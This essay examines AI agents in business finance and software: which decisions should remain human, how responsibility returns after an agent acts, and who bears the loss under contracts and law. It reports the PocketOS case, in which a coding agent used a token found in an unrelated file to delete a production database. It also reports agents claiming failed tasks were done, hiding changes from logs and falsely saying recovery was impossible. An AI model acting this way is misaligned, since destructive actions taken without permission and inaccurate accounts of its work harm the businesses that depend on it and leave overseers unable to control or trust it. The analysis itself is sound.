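The gap between workers and experts can be explained in more than one way. Workers have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they also know parts of the work that experts may not see, such as which supplier will forgive a late payment. The experts were judging what the technology needed from people, and they could be right about that even if a person should still make the decision for another reason.

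An employer doesn't have to let a clerk keep a decision because she wants to, since the company assigned her the work, but her wish can matter in practice. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less automation. If a company automates the parts of a job that people value and leaves them the approvals, they may no longer care much about the result.

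### Fixed lists, tiers and moving limits

People who accept all four grounds can still disagree about how to turn them into rules. A company or a legislature can list the decisions that agents may never make, sort decisions by risk, or let the limits shift as agents improve.

One advantage of a fixed list is that nobody has to interpret it when making a decision. California's insurers, for example, don't need to assess how risky a particular refusal is before they involve a physician. In business software, the ledger can enforce a listed rule automatically, so an agent can't get around it by arguing that a payment is urgent. A list also holds up better under commercial pressure, because a manager who is behind on her work can usually find a reason to treat a case as safe. And if a decision is reserved for humans because someone deserves a human answer, that reason still applies when agents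 improve.

But a list can require a person's approval without ensuring that the person really makes the decision. If California's physicians had hundreds of refusals a day to sign, they would be in the same position as the finance manager. Lists also tend to cover only the dangers their writers had in mind. A rule that a person must release every payment protects the company's money but doesn't cover a payment the agent never proposes.

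The best argument for sorting actions by risk is that it makes better use of people's time. The finance manager can do perhaps twenty careful reviews a day, and it makes no sense to use them on stationery orders. The AI Act requires oversight to match a system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. IMDA describes a similar approach in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reading a file needs no approval, editing files needs approval that lasts for the session, and network requests need approval too. A suspicious command may need a person's approval even if they have allowed similar ones before.

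This approach depends on whoever sorts the actions judging their risk correctly. The employers the ICO spoke to had apparently misjudged how automated their hiring was, and an agent may similarly misjudge an action's risk. People may also try to get around thresholds. If payments above €10,000 need approval, someone can avoid it by splitting a €14,000 electricity bill into two payments of €7,000. A change of bank details moves no money, so a system that ranks actions by amount would treat it as harmless.

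The argument for changing which decisions must remain human is strongest when people make those decisions badly. In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have reduced crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. These estimates come from simulations, and judges may have had aims other than preventing crime. But if the estimates are even roughly right, some defendants went to jail because a person decided instead of a better-informed machine, and a rule requiring a human decision would have harmed the defendants it was meant to protect.

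The same could happen to a patient whose doctor overlooks something an agent would have caught, or to a supplier who waits for a clerk to find time. A permanent rule based on what agents could do in 2026 would keep causing this kind of harm after the reason for the rule had gone. People's instincts may not prevent it either. Wheeler and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, which found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperformed humans.

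Knowing when to move the limit is difficult. If an agent makes 300 payments without a mistake, the company can rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. To rule out one above 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A busy accounts department could collect that evidence for routine payments within a year or so, but not for changes of bank details if it handles ten a year. After three years without a mistake on those, an error rate of nearly 10% would still be possible, and most of the changes would have been honest, so they wouldn't have tested whether the agent catches fraud. The vendor may also have replaced the model several times by then, and results from an old model are weak evidence about a new one.

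Whoever can change a limit on what agents decide may do so without good evidence. Under Article 22D of the UK GDPR, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that say what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could keep the law up to date with agents, or they could let a rushed signature count as a human decision. A company faces a similar temptation, on a smaller scale, to loosen its limits when its approval queue grows. It can reduce the danger by writing down beforehand what evidence would justify loosening a limit and what would justify tightening it again, such as a new model or a serious mistake.

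The limits may also be hard to move back, because the clerk may no longer be good at ranking invoices if she hasn't done it herself for two years. IMDA recommends that organisations train staff to maintain their "tradecraft and foundational skills", which would at least keep it possible to return the work to them.

### Sorting the invoices

Suppose the manufacturer tries each approach. Under a fixed list, only people may set the cash reserve, settle disputes, accept new bank details and release payments. Under tiers, a person makes any decision that involves more than €10,000, an important supplier or anything unusual. Under moving limits, the agent takes over a type of decision once its record on that type is long and good enough.

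| Decision | Fixed list | Tiers by risk | Moving limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much cash to keep back | Person | Person | Person |
| Whether an invoice matches the order and delivery note | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Paying the €14,000 electricity bill | Person | Person | Agent, after enough correct payments to known accounts |
| Making the packaging supplier wait longer | Agent, because no money leaves | Person, because the supplier is important | Person for now, because the damage can take months to show |
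| Paying for the disputed machine parts | Person | Person | Person, because every dispute is different |
| Paying the contractor's new account | Person | Person, despite the smaller amount | Person, because forgeries are too rare to measure the agent's record |

Although the three approaches differ, they all have a person set the cash reserve. The size of the reserve affects how much risk the company takes with its wages, and the people who run the company should make that choice, however accurate the agent has been. Once the treasurer has chosen a figure, the agent can apply it.

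There is a good case for letting the agent pay the electricity bill without a manager's approval. The account is known, the amount is easy to check, and waiting for a manager who is away could do more harm than letting the agent pay. Letting the agent delay payment to the packaging supplier is riskier, because the supplier may stop delivering and the company won't learn of this from the agent's record in time. Delaying looks safer only because the company still has the money and can pay tomorrow. A company that wants to hand over one of these two decisions should start with the electricity bill.

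## How does responsibility return to people after an agent has acted?

Suppose the clerk's agent pays the disputed €12,000 bill for machine parts in full. The money probably isn't lost, because the supplier is honest and wants to keep its customer. But somebody has to notice the payment, find out how it happened, get part of the money back, and explain to the supplier why the company paid a bill it was disputing.

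### From the agent back to a person

Responsibility begins to return to people when the agent stops, whether because it has finished, it has reached a question it can't settle, or a person has halted it. The best time to stop was before the payment, but the agent needed to know that a dispute is a reason to stop. It also needed to know whom to tell, because a message to a shared inbox that nobody reads on Fridays doesn't hand the matter to anyone.

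Next, the agent reports what it did. This report is a poor basis for the clerk's next move, because in most of the failed runs Zapier analysed, the agent reported the task as done. She needs a log that the ledger and the other programs write while the agent works, and that the agent can't edit. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a ServiceNow demonstration in which an agent carried a hidden instruction to set shipping charges to $1 and leave the change out of the log.

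The log should also contain the clerk's instruction word for word, the documents the agent opened, and the permissions it used for each action.

A person then accepts the result, corrects it or reverses it. Reversing a payment involves correcting the accounts and recovering the money. Bookkeepers normally add an opposite entry rather than delete the wrong one, so that both stay visible. The clerk can do that in a minute, but it doesn't bring back the €12,000. She could have cancelled the payment before the bank's cut-off. After that, she has to ask the supplier for a refund or a credit note, and the supplier can refuse.

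Finally, someone explains the outcome to the people it affected. That person needs to know the reason for the outcome and have the power to offer a remedy. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed often had neither that knowledge nor that power.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Much of this went wrong in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day after it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system kept for testing. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that an access key didn't work, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway,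 the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume, which held the live database and, by his account, its backups.

On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, then spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database, and he expected that to take weeks to sort out.

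The data had survived because Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tll Crane whether recovery was possible. Cooper was able to arrange the repair once he connected with Crane, and he told ABC News that his team restored everything 30 minutes later, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete.

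Two misleading reports made things worse. The first came from Railway's software, which showed the newer backups as unavailable after the deletion, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. This presumably led Crane to restore the old backup, which created the billing muddle. The second was the agent's "confession" when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken.

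The confession fits the known facts, but a language model can write a convincing account of its reasons even if they played no part in what it did. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a session in which Crane went through the logs on screen, makes this point and advises companies to demand the session log instead. ServiceNow sells software that keeps such logs, but the advice is sound without the product. An agent can also be wrong about what is still possible. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a 2025 case in which an agent from Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back.

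### Who could have prevented it, and who cleaned up

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that he replied to critics who said PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That fairly describes what he intended, but an agent has access if it can read a file containing a working key. Railway says narrower tokens were available but admits that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

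Railway had also had a warning. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted data immediately. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer describes deleting the wrong production volume through that interface on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS agent did the same. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. They were evidently not always permanent, because Railway recovered PocketOS's data after a post seen by millions of people.

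| Party | Where it could have stopped the loss | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept a powerful key where the agent could read it, and no recent copy of its data elsewhere | Rebuilt bookings by hand; explained the loss to customers and the public |
| Railway | Offered no undo on one of its two routes for deleting data | Restored the data, added the undo, published an explanation |
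| Cursor | Advertised guardrails that didn't stop the deletion | No public statement that Tom's Hardware had seen that week |
| Anthropic | Supplied a model that acted on a guess instead of asking | No public statement that Tom's Hardware had seen that week |
| Rental firms | Nowhere | Did emergency manual work while their own customers waited |

The rental firms had no part in the decision to use an agent, and most of their staff had probably never heard of Railway. The staff still had to explain to customers at the counter why nobody could find their bookings. Crane at least knew what had happened, but he could do little about the data until Railway acted.

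Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo to its programming interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). This is the most useful change to come out of the incident, because it works even if the agent ignores every rule. But if an agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the undo expires at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Railway emails a restoration link when a deletion is queued, which helps if someone reads that inbox at the weekend.

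A delay can also confuse whoever is watching. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a customer saw that the volumes were still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent could easily do the same. The undo also covers only whole volumes, not changes inside a database. In *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, another customer asked for help with missing rows in a table that recorded credits. Someone apparently from Railway replied that the company doesn't offer recovery for actions users have started themselves. An accounts department is more likely to need to repair individual records than to restore a whole volume, since an agent that marks the wrong invoices as paid changes entries in the ledger without deleting it.

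Besides an undo, Crane wanted confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, backups stored away from the data they protect, and published recovery times. Abdelwahab's reply covers the undo, the backups and clearer tokens but gives no recovery time, although the long wait for an answer was a large part of the harm.

ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, used the case in May to promote what he calls a kill switch. According to Lichtenberg, one button in the demonstration revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions through every system it had touched, and opened a security incident. That would help a company halt an agent and find out what it had done, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, because nobody would have known to press the button within nine seconds. The software has to block or delay the first irreversible action, and a stop button can then limit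 what follows.

### What the records of coding agents leave out

Nobody approved the deletion at PocketOS. Even when a person approves an agent's work, it can still be hard to establish later whether that person checked it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) looked for evidence of checking in the published documents for four coding agents: GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The study collected 121 items, including the agents' manuals, the manuals for the platform controls that apply to their work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

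They then followed a code change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running automatic checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event they asked the same five questions as for the clerk's payments, from who may act to what record remains, and also whether anything enforces the check.

Most of the providers' terms tell users to check what the agent produces, but they apply this duty to "output" in general. None of the 18 policy documents mentions plan approval, opening a pull request, running checks, review or merging. Words for the other four events occur, but in other senses, such as the assignment of a contract. The manuals describe the events in detail but do not state which of them would fulfil the duty to check output.

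Farrag and Saber found nothing in the collection that records whether a user has carried out this duty. GitHub's audit log records for 180 days that someone submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change or only commented on it. The pull request's page does label approvals, but neither the page nor the log shows what the reviewer looked at.

Some controls force a person to act, though the act may be only a click. By default, someone with write access has to approve automated workflows before they run on a pull request from Copilot, but that person can click through without reading. Farrag and Saber counted 15 mechanisms that hold work back until a check takes place. For 13 of them, the vendor's documentation describes a way to leave the mechanism off, turn it off or bypass it.

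Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but the agent can also do the checking. Cursor's PR Routing & Approval product scores the risk of each pull request and can approve those that fall below the user's risk limit and meet the user's other criteria. It withholds approval when an AI reviewer has reported findings that need a person's attention, and Cursor says the product doesn't replace a full code review.

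Farrag and Saber don't treat this as a contradiction, because a user can hand over the evaluation and still answer for it. They are concerned that the approval looks the same whether a person or the product made the judgement. GitHub's log has a field that marks agents, but they found nothing in the pages they read about whether it would mark an automation that runs under a team's shared account. On 1 September 2026, GitHub joined Cursor in offering automated approval, announcing that administrators can let Copilot's code review approve changes. The setting is off by default.

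The study examined documents, not conduct, so it can't show how often people skip the check. Farrag and Saber also report no dispute that depended on a missing record. Claims that something is undocumented are easy to get wrong, and other readers who tested eight such claims from the study refuted five. Further readings confirmed that the collection describes no record of the check, but a page outside it might still describe one.

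Farrag and Saber cite a study in which Peralta and colleagues manually inspected 717 agent-written pull requests from real projects. Of the requests that people merged, 15.4% showed explicit reviewer involvement and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Of those rejected, 33.1% had no observable reason for rejection. Someone may still have read the code without leaving a trace.

### Proposals for the disputed payment

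*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), proposes deciding before the work starts how responsibility will return to people. It argues that delegating a task should also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, limits and intent. It calls for stricter "liability firebreaks" for actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade. In a chain of agents, a firebreak would presumably be a point where someone has to take responsibility for what follows before the work continues.

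They also want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous in context and to challenge it or ask a person. They worry most about long chains, in which each agent simply passes the request on. Suppose the clerk's agent sends the machine-parts bill to a separate payment agent, with the amount and the account number but without the warehouse's note. The payment agent has no reason to object. A firebreak could still hold the payment until a named person accepted it.

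Friction would work better if the note came with the request, since the newest models Zhao and colleagues tested usually stopped when the records showed a problem. But someone has to review every challenge, and the finance manager already has more approvals than she can verify. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this limit and say it is crucial to find out how many agents one expert can reliably oversee. Until companies know that number, they should probably save firebreaks for payments that are both large and hard to recover.

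A simpler proposal is to give every agent a named owner. GitHub's terms already do something similar for machine accounts. A person has to set up the account, and its owner is ultimately responsible for what the machine does. But ownership can become less clear over time. According to Cursor's documentation, an automation runs under the account of the person who configured it until someone makes it team-owned, after which it runs under a shared account. People then have to find out who currently looks after the automation before they know whom to call.

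An owner would give the machine-parts supplier somebody to phone, but would be of little use without the power to stop the agent, ask for the refund and change the rule that caused the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Farrag and Saber cite, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over it. The clerk would be in that position if the company made her the owner of an agent whose settings she isn't allowed to change.

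One owner may also be too few, because several people helped to bring about the €12,000 payment. Farrag and Saber take up a suggestion by the software researcher Christoph Treude to connect responsibility to particular events in the work. They recommend that platforms record an approval differently from a comment, and that providers' terms identify each mode in which the product approves or acts without confirmation and state the user's duty in that mode. For the disputed bill, a company could divide things up like this:

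| Event | Who answers for it | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the goal | Clerk | Her sentence as she typed it, and how the agent read "overdue" |
| Granting access | Ledger administrator | The records the agent could open and the permissions it used |
| Choosing the invoice | Clerk | The documents the agent opened, including any note about damage |
| Releasing the payment | Finance manager | What her screen showed and what she checked |
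| Putting it right | Finance manager | The opposite ledger entry, the refund request and the call to the supplier |

With these entries, the company could tell apart mistakes that look the same on the bank statement. If the agent had no access to the warehouse's notes, the administrator should widen its access. If the agent opened the note and paid anyway, the ledger should block disputed invoices. If it flagged the dispute but the manager's screen left that out, someone needs to fix the screen. If the screen showed the dispute and the manager still released the payment, the company should check how many other payments she had to release that hour. Without the entries, the company would most likely email the clerk to be more careful.

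The main objection, which Farrag and Saber acknowledge, is that a compulsory record of checking may prove only that somebody filled it in. The company could reduce this problem by asking the manager for a fact she can learn only by checking, such as how many damaged parts the warehouse counted. That takes her a few minutes, so the company should ask for it only on disputed or unusually large invoices. The company also needs to keep the entries for longer than the 180 days that GitHub keeps its log, because an auditor may well ask about a payment a year after it was made.

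The finance manager can then truthfully tell the supplier that the company paid by mistake, still disputes the bill, and wants credit for the damaged half. If the supplier refuses, the record will show who did what, but someone still has to bear the loss.

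## Who bears the loss when an agent's action does harm?

If the machine-parts supplier keeps the €12,000, the company has at least paid somebody it dealt with. The contractor's invoice could turn out worse. Suppose the email with his new bank details was forged, the agent sent €9,000 to the account in it, and the money is gone by the time he calls to ask when he will be paid. Either he or the company will lose €9,000 unless somebody else covers the loss. The agent can't, because it owns nothing and no court can order it to pay.

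Who pays depends on the company's contract with the agent's provider and on the law that governs the company's dealings with the contractor. The managers may still blame someone who pays nothing.

### What providers' terms leave with the customer

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as of February 2026. Providers generally let users keep the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, assigns its rights in the output to users, who "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub requires Copilot users to ensure that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

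Several providers also limit their own losses. Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them, which means covering their losses from certain claims. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI does indemnify business customers against some claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features.

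Under these terms, programmers have the same duty to check the code however much the agent did alone, whether they accept one suggested line or let an agent rewrite a module overnight. Treude thinks this was reasonable when the tools only completed code under close supervision, but doubts that it still is.

Business agents outside programming seem to come with similar terms, although there is less evidence about them. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents in the study also cover those companies' general assistants. Under Anthropic's, the user bears the risk of "Actions" as well as output. Actions are defined to include manipulating software and interacting with systems, which would fit a payment quite well. SAP likewise leaves security to customers who connect agents through other companies' servers.

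A manufacturer would normally sign a commercial agreement instead of consumer terms, and a large one could negotiate the terms. But contracts for business software commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the manufacturer pays €200 a month for its agent, such a cap would limit its claim to €2,400, even if it could prove the vendor was at fault.

The terms bind only the company and the provider. The contractor never agreed to them, so the company can't use them as a reason not to pay him.

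### When an agent's action binds the company

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse AI agents. It starts from the definition in the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

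A legal agent's actions bind the principal when the agent has actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent, and apparent authority from what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose a company tells its buyer to spend no more than €5,000 at a time, and he orders goods for €8,000 from a supplier he has dealt with for years. If the supplier had no reason to know about the limit, the company must pay for the goods. It can then discipline the buyer and, in principle, claim the loss from him.

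An AI agent can commit the company in much the same way, but then there is no buyer to discipline or sue. The 2006 restatement says a computer program can't be a legal agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the failure of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it.

Kolt argues that the usual ways a principal controls an agent may also fail when the agent is an AI. A principal can offer a human buyer a bonus, monitor him, and sue him, but these methods might not work on an AI agent that makes decisions nobody can interpret and acts faster than anyone can follow. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability.

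American contract law dealt with part of this problem in 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

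So if the manufacturer's agent orders 1,000 cartons instead of 100 and the supplier's program accepts, the manufacturer probably has a contract for 1,000. The 1999 Act lets an individual avoid the effect of some errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. That doesn't help a company whose own agent made the error. The company would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, and its chances would be much better if the supplier knew or should have known that the order was wrong.

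A supplier's knowledge is harder to establish if the supplier was also using software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price of a cryptocurrency. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, since the program could only follow its instructions, and let the trades stand. This approach would be hard to apply to an AI agent that settles its own terms, because its developer may never have thought about cartons or their price.

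### Can the company say that the software did it?

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He bought two tickets, but the airline refused the refund because another page of the site said it did not allow applications after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot gave accurate information. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".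 He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that could only give information, not act in the airline's systems. The airline might also have done better if it had produced the contract terms that it said excluded its liability. Because it didn't, the tribunal never had to decide whether they would have worked. Still, the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that moves money, since a company responsible for what its software tells customers should also be responsible for what the software does.

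Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The section is narrow. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. If the manufacturer were in California, it could not argue in its defense that the agent chose the account by itself. It could argue that nobody could have spotted such a good forgery, or that the provider had changed the model the week before. The argument about the forgery comes close to the forbidden one, and judges will have to distinguish the two. The section also doesn't make anyone liable. The contractor would still need a legal claim, such as breach of contract, and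 he has one because the company hasn't paid him.

### When the vendor may be liable as well

A harder question is whether the software's maker can also be liable to outsiders. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a personnel software company, and was rejected each time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday but none of the employers, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

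The US laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be such an agent if Mobley's allegations were true. The court reasoned that employers would then have delegated to Workday a task they traditionally do themselves, rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating this task to software from delegating it to a person. The legal agent here is Workday, a company that can be sued and pay damages, so the court did not have to treat a program as a legal agent.

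Lin had asked Workday about an imaginary vendor that secretly builds its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, it seemed nobody would be. Lin also said that employers can't escape liability by delegating, so the ruling makes vendors possible defendants alongside employers.

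The theory is weakest on control because, as Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent*, a legal agent must be subject to the principal's control, and an employer can't see or direct how Workday's proprietary software ranks people. Chang answers that an unused right of control is enough, and that employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule them or cancel the contract. That standard seems too easy to meet, since a customer can cancel almost any service. But Chang also considers how much the software contributes to the decision, so a vendor whose product scores applicants could be liable, while one that only stores their files could not. By that test, the provider of an agent that picks invoices looks more like Workday than a database company. The contractor couldn't use the ruling, however, because the statutes behind it cover only employment.

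Lin ruled on the case again on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, saying that under California law a business in Workday's position answers directly for its own part in the hiring. She dismissed some newer claims because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

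No court has decided whether the tools discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that recruiters made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Applicants described the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. An applicant normally can't see whether software ranked him, so a claim can fail for lack of records even if its legal theory is sound.

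### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. The previous directive, from 1985, did not mention software. Member states must put the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and it covers products that reach the market from that date.

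The directive deals with several of the problems that agents cause for the people it protects. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect is excessively difficult, the court must presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect on such a claim.

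However, only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and data used professionally. The manufacturer therefore can't recover any of the missing €9,000. Nor can the contractor, who is a natural person but has suffered only a missed payment. The directive also wouldn't have covered the rental firms' booking records lost in the PocketOS deletion.

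The directive would matter if an agent's mistake in business software physically hurt someone, for instance by marking a safety repair as done when it wasn't. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so it also covers a company that builds its own agent. National contract and negligence law still governs ordinary business losses. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

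### Blame inside the company

A court can make the company pay without finding that anyone behaved badly. People inside the company will still want to know whose fault it was, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be no good answer. He reasoned, roughly, that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew enough about it and had enough control over it. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. He concluded that neither of them can fairly be held responsible, and that it makes no sense to blame the machine either. He called this a responsibility gap.

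When it is unclear who is responsible, organisations often blame the person closest to the agent's action. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but people are known to fail at this kind of monitoring, and Uber had chosen the conditions she worked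 under.

That is also the best reply to Matthias. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people decide how to design a technology and what practices to build around it. The manufacturer's managers couldn't have predicted that the agent would pay this forged account, but they could have predicted that an agent reading emails from strangers would eventually receive a forgery. They chose to let it edit supplier records, and they gave the finance manager 240 payments to approve in an hour. It is fair to hold them responsible for those choices, even though nobody chose the payment itself.

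The reply is weaker when the provider changes the model without telling anyone, because the company then didn't choose the set-up it has. The same gap can also appear inside the company. The company chose the permissions, but perhaps only in the sense that an administrator accepted the default settings and a director signed the contract without reading it, neither knowing what the other had done. Unless the company has named someone to answer for the set-up, it may well go back to blaming the clerk.

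Some legal systems limit how much of the loss an employer can pass on to employees. In Germany, employees pay nothing for damage they cause at work through slight negligence, and the employer usually bears part of the loss even for ordinary negligence. Employees have no similar protection against a bad appraisal for the same mistake.

### Who can prevent the loss, and who can pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and everyone is better off when precautions cost as little as possible. But the rule achieves little if that party can't pay.

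| Who bears the loss | What they can do to prevent it | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Word the goal carefully and report anything odd, within settings others chose | Hardly ever |
| The company using the agent | Set permissions and limits, require a phone call, decide how many payments one person approves | Usually, for a loss of this size |
| The agent's provider | Improve the model for every customer at once, and warn of changes | Depends on the provider, and on how many customers lose money together |
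| An insurer | Refuse cover or charge more if a company has weak controls | Yes, within the policy's limits and exclusions |

The clerk is the weakest candidate. Charging her would mostly teach her not to use the agent, or not to admit that she had.

Deciding whether the company or the provider should bear the loss takes some arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that forged bank details cost a typical company €3,000 a year. Phoning each supplier whose details change would cost the company €100 a year and prevent 90% of the loss, or €2,700. The provider could prevent a third of the loss by spending €1 million a year to make its agent better at stopping for such changes. That would save a single customer at most €1,000 a year, but across 10,000 customers who never phone their suppliers it would save €10 million, ten times what the provider spends.

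If all of them phone, each has only €300 of expected loss left, and a third of that across 10,000 customers is exactly the €1 million. The phone call is therefore the better first precaution, and only the company can arrange it. No customer can find or fix some other faults, such as an update that makes the agent misread a common invoice format. The provider can clearly prevent those losses more cheaply, but a cap of €2,400 gives it little reason to act except to keep its customers. Responsibility can move to the provider only if the contract allows it, so a customer that wants this has to negotiate a higher cap on such losses.

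An insurer can require the phone call as a condition of cover, but insurance doesn't itself prevent harm. It usually works by pooling many small losses that happen independently. Agents undermine this because one fault can affect many companies at once. If a faulty update costs each of 10,000 companies €5,000 on the same day, an insurer that covers them all faces €50 million in claims, and pooling hasn't spread the risk.

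Insurers have moved both to exclude losses from AI and to cover them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy might not pay when an agent misses one forgery in ten if that error rate was expected.

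### Following the contractor's €9,000

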